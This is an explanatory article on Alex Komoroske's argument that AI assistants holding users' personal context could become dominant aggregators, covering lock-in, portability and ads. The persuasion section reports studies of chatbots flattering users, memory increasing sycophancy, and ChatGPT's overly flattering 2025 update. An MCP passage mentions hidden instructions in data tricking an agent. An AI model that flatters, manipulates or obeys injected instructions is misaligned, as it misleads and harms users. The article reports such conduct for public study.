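# Alex Komoroske on AI assistants as aggregators and the risk of centralized AI platforms

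## Who is Alex Komoroske, and in what sense is an AI assistant an aggregator?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT collect a growing amount of information about their users, including past conversations, files and facts they have inferred. Alex Komoroske, a former product director at Google, argues that this information could make an AI assistant a more powerful *aggregator* than a search engine or a social network. An aggregator is a company that wins the direct relationship with users, so suppliers must accept its terms to reach them. Komoroske accepts that a few companies may end up owning the best AI models, but he worries about what happens if the same companies also hold the personal information that makes a model useful to a particular person.

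The podcaster Michael Garfield says in *AI Doesn't Have To Be This Way feat. Alex Komoroske* that Komoroske spent 13 years at Google, working on Chrome's web platform, Search and augmented reality, and later led corporate strategy at the payments company Stripe. Komoroske and Bernhard Seefeld then founded Common Tools, a startup that aims to let people keep their personal data private and still use it with software from many makers. Most weeks, Komoroske also publishes "Bits and Bobs", a collection of short notes on technology and organizations.

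Komoroske's broadest written version of the argument is *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, an essay published on the technology site Techdirt on 16 June 2025. In July 2025 the media company Every released a long podcast interview, with its text in Every's *Transcript*. On 14 July it published *Why Aggregators Ate the Internet*, an essay on how browser security rules push data toward companies that already have a lot of it. Komoroske gave the opening talk at O'Reilly's AI Codecon on 9 September 2025, under the same title as the Techdirt essay, and announced it on the mailing list *komoroske-updates*. *Will One AI Rule Us All?* (Robert Wright, 2025), a conversation with Komoroske recorded on 18 November 2025, has segments on what an aggregator is and how an assistant's memory locks users in. Komoroske continues the argument into 2026 in the weekly notes, which are fragments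 and give a better idea of where Komoroske's thinking is going than of a finished case.

### Aggregation theory

This sense of "aggregator" comes from *aggregation theory*, which Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the newsletter Stratechery, set out in 2015. Thompson starts from a chain in which suppliers make something, distributors carry it, and users consume it. Before the internet, every transaction was costly and users always far outnumbered suppliers. Distributors therefore got more leverage from tying themselves to suppliers than from courting users, as Thompson explained in a passage quoted in tl;dr sec's *Aggregation Theory*. Local newspapers did well under these conditions. Printing presses were expensive, readers and advertisers attracted each other, and many papers had little or no local competition.

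The internet made distributing digital goods free and transactions nearly free, so distributors could deal directly with users all over the world. Suppliers became plentiful and interchangeable, and power moved to whoever could help users find what they wanted. In the 2024 Stratechery article *Aggregator's AI Risk*, Thompson gives Google as the main example. Readers had scattered across countless publishers, but they began their searches at Google, and the advertising money went there too.

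In 2017, Thompson wrote a stricter definition in Stratechery's *Defining Aggregators* as a reference for later articles. Under this definition, a company must meet all three conditions to be an aggregator, no matter how successful it is.

- **A direct relationship with users.** Users may pay, hold an account or simply come back regularly. People who search on Google without logging in count.
- **No marginal cost of serving a user.** A marginal cost is the cost of serving one more person. Thompson lists three kinds: making the good or service, delivering it, and handling the transaction. For Google, one more searcher adds almost nothing to any of them.
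- **A falling cost of winning new users.** Once an aggregator has enough users, suppliers come on its terms, the extra suppliers attract more users, and those users attract more suppliers. Websites work hard to be easy for Google to find, and a whole industry, search engine optimization, sells them help with it.

An ordinary company fails the third condition because its first customers are the ones its product suits best, and each later group costs more to persuade. Thompson therefore generally excludes any business that creates the value for its customers in-house. Apple's hardware business and Amazon's traditional retail operation also fail the test, since both spend real money on every additional customer. Apple's App Store passes because outside developers supply the apps.

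An aggregator also differs from a *platform*, although Thompson does not always use the two words consistently (the 2017 article opens by treating them as synonyms). Thompson's *Platforms vs Aggregators*, on Stratechery, contrasts Amazon, an aggregator, with Shopify, a platform that merchants use to run their own shops. Komoroske distinguishes the two in a January 2024 note, *Platforms and aggregators both enable new kinds of experiences in their ecosystem*. A platform supports other people's products from below, while an aggregator supports them from above, through its hold on consumer demand, and sets a ceiling on what they may do. Komoroske gave Every an example from Google, where other teams would not support a proposed feature that might attract 50,000 users. As a company grows, a feature must promise more users before the company will consider it, and on services that a few aggregators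 control, users get only the features that meet that threshold.

Komoroske's definition of an aggregator is much shorter than Thompson's. Komoroske told Every that aggregators try to capture all demand, which leaves suppliers no choice but to come to them. This definition combines Thompson's first and third conditions and omits the second, which is about cost.

Komoroske probably picked up the term "aggregator" from common industry usage, partly at second hand, without adopting Thompson's formal definition. Neither the Techdirt nor the Every essay names Thompson. The January 2024 note credits "Gordon", probably Gordon Brander, whom Downes names as the author of an essay on aggregators. An essay that appears to be the same one, Squishy Computer's *Aggregators aren't open-ended*, does credit Thompson with the concept. Komoroske also reads Stratechery. *Bits and Bobs 3/3/25* (2025) quotes at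 length from an interview there with the analyst Benedict Evans. Others use the term even more loosely. John Battelle (2026), in *Get An Agent Who Works For You*, links to Thompson's definition and then counts Apple as an aggregator of "device usage".

### The model and the context above it

Komoroske's argument depends on separating the *model* from the *context*, which a ChatGPT user experiences as one thing. The model is the trained language model itself. It receives text, returns text and keeps nothing afterwards, so engineers call it stateless. The context is the stored information about a user. If an assistant seems to remember someone's job or diet, other software has saved those facts and adds them to the text the model receives with the next question. In the interview with Every, Komoroske calls the model and the context separate layers and considers the context, the upper layer,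 more important. If several good models are available and none remembers anything about the user, it matters less which one the user picks.

The two layers are also very different businesses. In his notes from March 2025, Komoroske observes that customers can easily replace a service that stores nothing between requests, while one that does store something becomes more valuable to each user the more they use it. Language models are the replaceable kind and are very expensive to build, which Komoroske calls "Not a great business!" He compares their makers to the companies that laid the internet's cables. Society gained a lot of capacity, but a cable's owner lost all power over prices as soon as someone laid a second cable beside it.

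This is why Komoroske worries more about memory than about big models in the Techdirt essay. Komoroske accepts that models cost so much to build, and gain so much from scale, that a few companies may have to own them. But Komoroske fears that those companies will also store everyone's personal context and sell it with the model as one package, so that users cannot leave one provider for another.

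The separation may not last. Dan Shipper, who conducted the Every interview, asked whether models might in five years update themselves as they talk to a user. Komoroske did not know, but pointed out that training takes months. If models did learn this way, part of a user's history would be stored in the model, and the user would lose it by switching to another.

Komoroske also assumes that anyone can buy access to good models. This was reasonable in 2025, because OpenAI had opened its models to outside developers before it launched ChatGPT, and competitors had to match it. But in April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos, then its most advanced model, to a limited number of companies. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, Thompson suggests that Anthropic did this partly because computing power was scarce and it wanted to protect its prices. He expects OpenAI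 and Anthropic to compete more directly with the software companies that build on their models. If the leading laboratories keep their best models for their own products, users could move all their context to an independent assistant and still get worse answers. Open models reduce this problem, and Thompson regards them as the laboratories' real long-run competition.

### A chatbot against Thompson's three conditions

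**Direct relationship.** A chatbot easily meets this criterion, because people open it themselves and usually have an account. But most of them open it on a phone that runs Apple's or Google's software. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that both companies still own the operating system and "the cash register". Even Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, reached many of its first users through Apple's App Store. (An agent is an assistant that carries out tasks, such as shopping, as well as answering questions.) Assistant companies therefore have a direct relationship with their users, but for now it depends partly on another aggregator's platform.

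AI assistants fit Aggregation Theory poorly on marginal cost, because computing each answer costs money. "Reasoning" models cost more because they generate a lot of intermediate text before they answer. In January 2025 Doug O'Laughlin of Fabricated Knowledge concluded that marginal costs had come back and that "the era of Aggregation Theory is behind us." Thompson had already described the aggregator's position as "much more precarious" in the 2024 Stratechery article, partly because computing and data were getting more expensive and partly because no single AI could give answers that pleased everybody.

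Thompson replied to O'Laughlin in the April 2026 Stratechery article that a company that owns AI chips will run them at full capacity, because it has already paid for them and the electricity costs little by comparison. The company still has to choose what to run on them. Thompson therefore calls the problem one of *opportunity cost*, because computing power that goes to one customer is not available for another. For example, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that a growth measure for Azure, the company's cloud business, would have been over 40 if Azure had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had given some of them to its own products and research.

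The same reasoning changes the outlook for consumer assistants. ChatGPT's huge user base uses computing power that OpenAI could sell to businesses, and Thompson now considers those users a burden until advertising pays for them. Meta has no cloud business, so it gives up much less by serving consumers. Thompson still thinks the best products will attract the most users, who will bring in the money to buy chips: "owning demand will ultimately trump owning supply."

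This only partly rescues the theory. In 2017 Thompson included the cost of making the service among the costs that an aggregator avoids. The 2026 article lists only distribution and transactions as preconditions, which is closer to the original 2015 version. In a 2017 footnote, he admits that all fixed costs become marginal in the very long run, but sets the point aside because an aggregator's fixed costs per user are tiny. That is hard to say of agents that work for hours unattended. Thompson concedes that companies can no longer assume they can serve everyone, and wonders whether supply might matter most after all if more computing power makes products better. An assistant is cheap to distribute but expensive to run, so it meets only a weaker form of the second condition. This does limited damage to Komoroske's argument, because high running costs make it harder to offer everyone a free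 assistant but also favor the few rich companies that the argument is about.

**Suppliers and falling acquisition costs.** A plain chatbot also fits this criterion poorly. In 2024 Thompson noted that, for the user, the abundance of supply disappears and "there is simply one answer". A company that produces this answer with its own model creates the value in-house, which disqualifies it as an aggregator under the 2017 rule.

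Agents are different because they need shops, airlines and apps in order to act on a user's behalf. The summary of Thompson's *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation* (2026) calls agents "the ultimate Aggregators." In a passage that Manton Reece (2026) quotes, Thompson reasons that apps were "just the vehicle" for getting something done, and that people will stop caring about them once they can reach the result directly. Reece worries that this would give Meta more centralized power. Komoroske took a similar view in a February 2026 note, *ChatGPT Apps are the Apple move*, about small applications that run inside a chatbot. He argues there that whoever controls the host controls "distribution, policy, identity, and economics."

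So far, only some suppliers have agreed to work with AI assistants. Walmart joined the checkout service inside ChatGPT, according to Stratechery's *Commoditizing Suppliers*. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, and the travel company Expedia was trying to keep its place as a middleman, according to Thompson's summaries in *AI*. A small website could hardly risk disappearing from Google, but Amazon can refuse an agent because it has its own customers and warehouses, though Thompson sees room for a deal.

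The sales figures are also hard to interpret. *Agentic Commerce and Cart Construction* (Thompson, 2026) reports data from Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, for Black Friday, 27 November 2026. Spending through agents was 95% higher than on the previous Friday, and a third of the shoppers who used an agent were making their first such purchase. Shopify's president said that sales in its Shop app that came through AI agents were about 3.3 times those of a year earlier. These growth rates are given without the underlying sales totals, and the analyst Eric Seufert called the outcome disappointing, given how few such purchases there must have been in 2025. Thompson, who discloses that Stripe sponsors Stratechery, replies that the figures measure the wrong thing. Thompson had spent heavily with an agent's help, but Stripe's total included none of that money.

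Seufert and Thompson disagree less than they seem to. Seufert expects agents mainly to find products and leave the user to pay on the retailer's own site. Google does roughly the same, and that made it an aggregator even though it never handled the checkout. An assistant could gain the same power over which shops people see even if agents made few purchases. There is still little evidence for this, and Thompson admits to relying on personal anecdotes.

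Komoroske's case does not rest entirely on suppliers. In Thompson's loop, one person's use of Google helps other users by drawing in more websites. The March 2025 notes call context a "personal moat" because each use makes the service better for that same user, whether or not Amazon ever lets the agent in. An assistant with no outside suppliers could keep its users this way, although Thompson would not call it an aggregator. If suppliers join too, the company has Google's advantage as well as the one from context, which Google Search never needed because it works well enough for people it knows nothing about.

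## Why would personal data gather in one assistant, and how hard is it to leave?

To explain how one company comes to hold so much context, Komoroske starts with browser security. A browser runs code from many websites, including sites the user has never visited. The *same-origin policy* stops code from one site from reading another site's data. (An origin is roughly a domain, such as google.com.) Without this policy, a recipe page in one tab could read the email open in another. Komoroske uses the term *same origin paradigm* for a wider design, also found in phone apps, that ties data to whichever site or app collected it.

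In "Why Aggregators Ate the Internet", Komoroske argues from this design to concentration in roughly six steps:

1. **Sites and apps keep their data apart.** A new app starts out knowing nothing about its user.
2. **The user has to carry data across by hand.** Someone planning a trip may have flights in email, a hotel booking in another app and restaurant tips in a document, and has to copy and paste between them.
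3. **Trusting a newcomer is all or nothing.** A user who lets an app see their photos for one purpose is in effect trusting its owner, now and in future, with any use of them.
4. **People choose the service that already has their data.** This takes less effort and feels safer.
5. **That service's lead grows.** More data makes it more useful, which brings in more users and more data. Komoroske calls this the "aggregation ratchet".
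6. **An assistant strengthens the pull.** It can help plan a day if it sees the calendar, email and documents together. If it sees only fragments, its advice is generic.

The all-or-nothing choice comes from what Komoroske calls the *iron triangle*. He argues that today's systems can safely combine only two of three things: untrusted code, sensitive data and network access. A stranger's program with access to both sensitive data and the network could find a bank login and send it to a thief.

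| | Untrusted code | Sensitive data | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Yes | Only what the user gives that site | Yes |
| Phone app | No, because the app store reviews it first | Yes | Yes |
| Traditional desktop program | Yes | Yes | Yes, which makes installing it riskier |

Komoroske considers this a good security model in many ways because it lets people safely click on unfamiliar links. He objects to what happens when people later want to use their data somewhere else.

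### A calendar and an assistant

In the interview, Komoroske gives the example of a startup whose clever new scheduling tool competes with a similar feature in Google Calendar. Google already has the user's appointments, but the startup does not, and the user does not know how well the startup protects data or how it plans to make money. Many people will pick Google even if the startup's tool is better.

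Suppose someone has talked to one assistant for two years and a rival launches with a somewhat better model. The old assistant has a record of their job, their children's schools and how they like their emails written, all of which the new one would have to learn. Moving this record is also harder than moving a calendar, which is a list of dated events that other calendar programs can read. Much of what an assistant stores is material its user never deliberately entered and may never have read, so they cannot easily retype it for a new assistant. Werdmuller (2026), in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, quotes a report on a study which found that, of the stored memories it examined, ChatGPT had created 96% without being asked. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

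### Why cheap software could make this worse

AI has made software much cheaper to write. Komoroske thinks this could give people tools that no company would have built before, such as one that tracks a family's dietary restrictions across several calendars. But under the present design, each new tool is another silo that starts out empty. Komoroske borrows a comparison from the researcher Geoffrey Litt and co-authors, who liken using AI to write software under these conditions to "bringing a talented sous chef to a food court." The more tools people have, the more data they must copy, and the more attractive a single assistant with all the data becomes, so cheaper software may not help small competitors.

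Komoroske (2026), in *Bits and Bobs 1/19/26*, adds that software was the valuable part in the desktop era, but now that anyone can write a restaurant recommender, the advantage goes to whoever has the data to make good recommendations. He also thinks that the first piece of data from a new source is worth far more than another piece from a source already connected. If so, a company that has already connected someone's email, calendar and documents has a large head start.

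Komoroske gives a reason for doubt in the same notes, where he writes that most code does dull integration work, moving data from one format to another, and that language models are very good at it. The investors Weinberg and Hawes, who cite Komoroske's vision with approval, likewise call language models a "universal translator" between data formats. Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) similarly suggests that a service may be able to import data without first agreeing on a shared format with the sender. (The Data Transfer Initiative is a nonprofit that works with technology companies to help people move their data.) Language models therefore solve much of the format problem, but they don't help if the company holding the data won't release it.

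### Did browser security cause the concentration?

The same origin paradigm developed over more than a decade, although the essay attributes it to a quick fix that Netscape's browser team made "one night in the 1990s". That night's work may have produced one part of the design. Komoroske gives a more gradual account in the Every interview. Early web servers kept no record of visitors and gave everyone the same page. When cookies, small pieces of data that let a site recognize a returning browser, were introduced, browser makers had to decide which sites should get them back. The domain was the easiest answer, and browser makers reused it when JavaScript and local storage raised the same question. Netscape introduced cookies in 1994 and JavaScript in 1995, but browsers did not widely support local storage until the late 2000s.

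The link between the same-origin policy and phones is weaker still. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's *How One 1990s Browser Decision Created Big Tech’s Data Monopolies*, which summarizes the essay, traces Android's separation of apps to Unix instead. Unix kept the users of a shared computer apart, and Android reused the feature by giving every app its own user account. Android does work this way. Another commenter, Mark Murphy, who has written books on Android development, objects that the same-origin policy applies only to browsers and that phone apps do have ways to exchange data.

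Desktop computers don't fit the argument well. Programs on a PC could generally read each other's files, which is why Komoroske praises the file system, yet Microsoft dominated both operating systems and office software. The anonymous commenter recalls that many Windows programs exchanged data badly even though no security barrier separated them and Microsoft tried to make it easy. Somebody still had to write the code to read a competitor's format, and a company that already dominates its market has little reason to do so.

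The same-origin policy also does not stop companies' servers from exchanging data. Google's servers can send a user's calendar to a startup if the user agrees and Google allows it. The usual method is OAuth, a standard that gives one service limited access to an account on another without sharing the password. OAuth can restrict the startup to reading one kind of data, so access does not have to be all or nothing. Komoroske is right, however, that OAuth cannot control what the startup does with the data afterwards.

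Many users do not seem to mind sharing their personal data. Komoroske acknowledged in an interview with Every that plenty of startups begin by asking for access to the user's Gmail, and that most people, especially early adopters, don't really care. Shipper, who interviewed him, runs one of these startups. In *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), the Data Transfer Initiative wrote that people were also giving the AI agent OpenClaw all their personal data, including local files and login credentials, which it considers "wildly insecure".

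Companies' reluctance to share data may be a bigger obstacle than users' caution. Lisa Dusseault of the Data Transfer Initiative wrote in August 2026 that trust, rather than data formats, is the biggest barrier to moving data between services. A service that wants to receive data often has to apply by hand to each company that holds it, and those companies can refuse or change their minds. Companies have also restricted access when no browser rule required them to. *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) cites Reddit, Twitter and Meta, which closed or began charging for their *APIs*, the interfaces that let outside software request data. Salesforce, which owns Slack, limited the workplace search company Glean's access to Slack while launching a competing product.

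There are other well-known reasons why a few companies came to dominate the internet:

- **Network effects.** People joined Facebook because their friends were there. Being able to copy their photos to another site would not have moved their friends.
- **Economies of scale.** Komoroske himself says that Google ranks results largely by learning from everyone's searches and clicks. This takes a huge number of users, but no access to any one person's calendar or email.
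- **Default placement.** Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' devices and browsers. In 2024 a US court found that such deals had helped it keep its monopoly illegally.
- **Acquisitions.** Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google bought YouTube, along with their users.

Isolated data probably contributed, but it explains Facebook and Google Search less well than these causes do. The explanation fits best where one company combines many kinds of personal data, as Google does with email, calendars and documents. An assistant is much closer to this case, so the argument may work better as a forecast about assistants than as an explanation of the internet's history.

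### What it takes to leave

A user is locked in when leaving is so much trouble that they stay even if a rival is better. In the January 2026 notes, Komoroske describes a "switch cost floor", meaning that a provider has no need to fix any annoyance that bothers users less than leaving would. For example, an American fed up with State Department paperwork could in theory try to become an EU citizen, but nobody does it for that reason.

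Leaving an AI assistant became noticeably easier between 2025 and 2026. In September 2025 the Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge wrote that users could customarily download their conversations, though it was unsure this would last. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, users on free and paid personal plans can download theirs. But an archive is of limited use if no other assistant can read it, and importing came later. In July 2026, Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, described the move as simple for people who know where to look. Google's *ICYMI* (2026), a post from 19 November, invites users to bring chat files and AI-written summaries from other apps into Gemini.

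A user can move a summary of their data between assistants without any formal cooperation between the companies. They ask the old assistant to write out everything it has stored about them, then paste the answer into the new one. With a prompt that 9to5Mac reproduced, the user requests their instructions, personal details, projects, tools, preferences and corrections, in their own words where possible. The prompt works in any direction between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

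Some personal data may not carry over when people switch assistants. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that importing is experimental and that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. These could include the family and health matters that make an assistant feel personal. In September 2026, Chris Riley of the Data Transfer Initiative called progress "inconsistent and very incomplete", especially for imports. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data sent directly from one company to another, but few services do this. Riley adds that agents are harder to move than chatbots because the personal data that shapes their work is richer and its location is less clear. As assistants take on more tasks, chat exports may therefore cover less of this data.

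Users may also want to leave some data behind. In Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026), Lena Slachmuijlder describes Selective Memory, a tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology that flags sensitive conversations in a ChatGPT or Claude export so users can remove them before moving the rest. For now, users have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time, which few people will do.

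It is also unclear how much two years of context helps an assistant. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, considers memory the most important improvement in chatbots and finds that a new chatbot needs a lot of input at first. But Grush also finds that too much memory makes chatbots worse, and recommends cleaning it out regularly. If this is common, a good one-page summary might carry over much of the benefit to a new assistant, and the second year of chats might add little to the first.

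Some people have left. The Data Transfer Initiative reported in March 2026 that people were choosing assistants for their values rather than their performance, sometimes in quick reaction to the news. This is evidence against strong lock-in, but the organization gave no numbers. ChatGPT had also only begun drawing on all of a user's past chats in April 2025, so those who left had less than a year of that kind of memory to lose.

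Some people use several assistants at once, which makes leaving any one of them easier. Komoroske told Every about having dozens of chats with both ChatGPT and Claude. Changes in market share are a poor test of lock-in, because an assistant can lose share when new users choose its rivals, even if all its existing users stay. A better test would be whether people with a long stored history leave less often than equally heavy users who have turned memory off, which the companies could check from their own records.

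Whether people leave an assistant also depends on the quality of competing models. Moure and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that free open models such as Kimi K2 had become competitive, and that products like the code editor Cursor let users pick the model they preferred. Users therefore have more alternatives, but if all the models are about equally good, even a modest amount of trouble in switching will keep people where they are. A much better rival could attract them despite their stored context. Komoroske welcomes interchangeable models, but they could make context a stronger source of lock-in.

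### The context flywheel and the side doors

Moure and colleagues describe a "context flywheel" in which each conversation or uploaded file improves an assistant's answers, better answers attract more users, and more users bring more data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) similarly holds that lasting advantage increasingly comes from understanding individuals over time, and not from network size alone. Moure and colleagues are not independent of Komoroske, whom they thank for reading or commenting on their article.

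Stored context mainly helps the user it describes, as Komoroske's phrase "personal moat" implies, unless the company also learns from its users as a group. The flywheel therefore better explains why users stay than why new ones arrive. Moure and colleagues also supply a counterexample in Cursor, which went from nothing to more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 18 months, against established companies with more user data.

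Their remedy relies on open protocols, above all the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP is a shared set of rules for connecting AI applications to other services. A service such as GitHub runs an MCP server, which gives the application a list of available tools. The application passes the list to the model along with the user's question. If the model outputs a request to use a tool, the application sends it to the server and returns the result to the model. Each assistant and each service needs to support MCP only once, so connecting 10 assistants to 100 services takes 110 implementations instead of as many as 1,000 separate connectors. By July 2025, there were more than 5,000 MCP servers.

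MCP might also help people switch. Alex Bainter of the Data Transfer Initiative suggests that an agent connected to two services could copy a user's data from one to the other. But this would let another company see the data, and instructions hidden in the data could trick the agent into mishandling it.

The larger problem is that MCP gives access only to what a service chooses to share. Platforms tend to offer posts and files but not the profiles they have inferred about their users. In mid-2025, OpenAI did not let outside developers read a person's ChatGPT memories, even with that person's consent. Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, propose that assistants run their own MCP servers so that rivals could request a user's memories, but note that no standard exists for what such a server should provide. They also concede that open protocols do not guarantee competition.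 The web and email both run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate browsers and email, which they attribute to better products that work well together.

Benn Stancil (2025), in *Producer theory*, doubts that anyone will control context. He observes that workplace tools already read from each other: Slack takes in documents from Notion, Notion takes in conversations from Slack, and ChatGPT connects to both. Aggregation theory's one-way chain doesn't fit this arrangement, because every company is supplier, distributor and user at once. Instead of one front door there are "agents crisscrossing through hundreds of side doors." If everyone can collect the same information, Stancil argues, the most valuable position may belong to whoever produces something new. He also allows that the confusion may be temporary and that one company may eventually win.

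Salesforce's treatment of Glean shows that a company can cut off access to data when a competitor starts using it. Stancil is also writing about offices, where the same documents pass through many tools and an employer can insist that its suppliers work together. Connectors could similarly make a person's email and calendar available to every assistant. But private conversations with ChatGPT, and the conclusions its software draws from them, usually have no copy in Slack or Notion. That context stays scarce unless the company that owns the assistant releases it, and the export tools of 2026 release only part of it.

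## What could the company that holds the context do with it?

Komoroske wrote the Techdirt essay as a reply to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published six days earlier on 10 June 2025, predicted that AI would speed up science and make people much richer, at a pace they could cope with. Komoroske finds this appealing but objects that Altman leaves out how the technology will reach people and who will control it. The result could be a "digital dictator", an AI system that knows people better than they know themselves and steers society toward prosperity.

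Komoroske does not expect the dictator to mean harm. He worries that a single system everyone depends on leaves no room for error, no way to correct its course and no escape. Saying there is no escape is an exaggeration as long as users can take at least part of their history to a rival.

Altman's essayIn his essay, Altman addresses the concentration of power more than this reply suggests. He wants to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country." But this passage concerns access to powerful AI. Altman also expects the industry to build an "extremely personalized" brain for the world, and he does not discuss who would store the personal information or whether users could move it. Komoroske is therefore right about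 the gap that matters most to his argument.

Altman and Komoroske both use social media as a warning. Altman calls feeds an example of misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Komoroske puts more of the blame on the business model, because a company that earns money from attention will build products that hold it, even if its engineers know how to build something better.

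### A memory and a dossier

"A dossier is not for you; it is about you," Komoroske writes. A memory and a dossier could contain the same facts, but the user can inspect and benefit from a memory, while a dossier serves whoever keeps it. A note that someone worries about their weight could help an assistant suggest meals, but it could also help a company choose when to show them an ad for a diet plan.

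Komoroske told Every about a prompt from the software developer Simon Willison that made ChatGPT print its profile of the user. He said such a profile could include insecurities about weight and an estimate of how many recent conversations had been "bad". In 2025, ChatGPT users could view and delete individual saved memories, but they had no similar list of what the system drew from their past chats.

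Komoroske (2025), in *Bits and Bobs 9/2/25*, guesses that it would be more embarrassing to have this dossier shown on a screen than one's Gmail history. The email probably reveals more, but a reader would have to study it at length to reach the kind of conclusions the dossier already contains.

The Techdirt essay predicts that a platform will first offer memory and personalization, then subtly steer users toward sponsored content, and finally nudge them, too slightly for them to notice, toward behavior that benefits the platform. Komoroske does not think this requires bad intentions. He writes that people at OpenAI sincerely want to build beneficial AI, and he told Every that there was no "nefarious plan" and that in Altman's place he would do what OpenAI is doing. He also accepts that a few companies may have to own the models.

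These concessions make the argument harder to dismiss because it does not depend on anyone's character. They also make it less certain, because OpenAI has other incentives, such as keeping the trust of businesses and subscribers, and Komoroske does not show that advertising would outweigh them.

### Search engine, feed and assistant

Komoroske never compares the three kinds of product systematically. His scattered remarks, together with how the products work, suggest the following comparison:

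| | Search engine | Social feed | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Searches and clicks | What people watch, like and linger on, and whom they know | Goals, worries and reasons in the user's own words, plus any connected files |
| What it can say | Ranks other people's pages and shows ads beside them | Selects and orders other people's posts and ads | Writes a new answer for one person and responds to objections |
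| What it can do | Sends the user to a site | Keeps the user scrolling or sends them to a site | Compares products, fills in forms and, as an agent, buys things |

The points about the assistant's knowledge and speech are Komoroske's own. When OpenAI announced ads, he wrote that an "intimate friend who knows everything about you" and argues extremely well is very different from a search engine with ads. In the Every interview, he said that a language model can rephrase any message to appeal to a particular person. In the slides for the AI Codecon talk, he calls such an assistant "a double agent" and contrasts it with an agent that belongs to the user. The feed column and most of the last row are inferred from how the products work.

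OpenAI describes the first difference in much the same way when it sells ads. Its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) tells marketers that people can now explain their goals, priorities and constraints instead of just typing a few keywords.

The assistant's advantage has limits. A feed reaches people who have not asked for anything, and it can show them what their friends approve of. Through Gmail, Maps and Chrome, Google also knows much more about people than what they search for. Someone who asks an assistant for advice can ask it to defend that advice, or ask another assistant the same question.

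### Does knowing someone make a model more persuasive?

The evidence on whether personal information makes an AI more persuasive is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online with either a person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, its persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human's.

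A much larger study, Hackenburg and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Using personal data to tailor the arguments moved opinions by less than one additional point on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These two methods also tended to make the models less accurate.

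This is awkward for Komoroske, who thinks the context matters more than the model. A company trying to manipulate its users might gain more from retraining the model than from reading their files. But neither experiment gave a model anything like two years of someone's private conversations, and both measured political opinions. Context may matter more for shopping, where the seller needs to know what a person lacks, can afford and is anxious about.

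Komoroske also predicts that a company that depends on engagement will build "sycophantic AI", which tells users what they want to hear. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

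Stored context may add to the problem. In *Interaction context often increases sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that memory profiles produced the largest increases in agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample is small, but the study directly tests the link between memory and flattery.

None of this requires advertising. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented Archive of Human Candor Is Dangerous* notes that ChatGPT became overly flattering in 2025, before it carried ads. OpenAI withdrew the update responsible and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. If people prefer flattery, a company that relies on subscriptions also has a reason to supply it.

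### Features that nobody builds

A company with captive users could also neglect them, as the switch cost floor implies. Komoroske expects such a company's products to end up "maximally used but minimally liked".

The same company will also ignore small groups. Komoroske's colleagues at Google considered 50,000 users too few and wanted 50 million. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October 2026, so 50,000 people would be about one in 24,000 of them.

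In the Every interview, Shipper objected that startups would build these features anyway, and that some would grow to 50 million users. Komoroske agreed that cheap, interchangeable models make this easier, but answered that startups lack the data and can't get it. The company that holds the data has little reason to build the features.

In the September 2025 notes, Komoroske gives the small example of a travel-booking site run by Chase, his bank. The site could remember his children's birthdays and fill in the right guest ages. This would save a little time, but he would have to give sensitive information to a bank with no other need for it. An assistant that already knew the birthdays could fill in the ages without that risk, if anyone at the company thought the feature was worth building.

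This argument is weaker for assistants than for ordinary software, because a user can ask an assistant for something unusual in plain words without a product manager having to approve it first. The company is more likely to neglect users' wishes about things that only it can change, such as tools for inspecting memory, the quality of exports, or the number of ads. So far the large assistants compete hard enough that this remains mostly a prediction.

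### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman had called ads a "last resort", as Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a US test on the free tier and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. More expensive plans would stay free of ads. The company set several limits:

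- Ads do not influence answers, and appear separately from them with a label.
- Advertisers cannot see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off ad personalization and clear the data used for it.
- During the test, ads do not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics, or in accounts that OpenAI knows or predicts belong to minors.
- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

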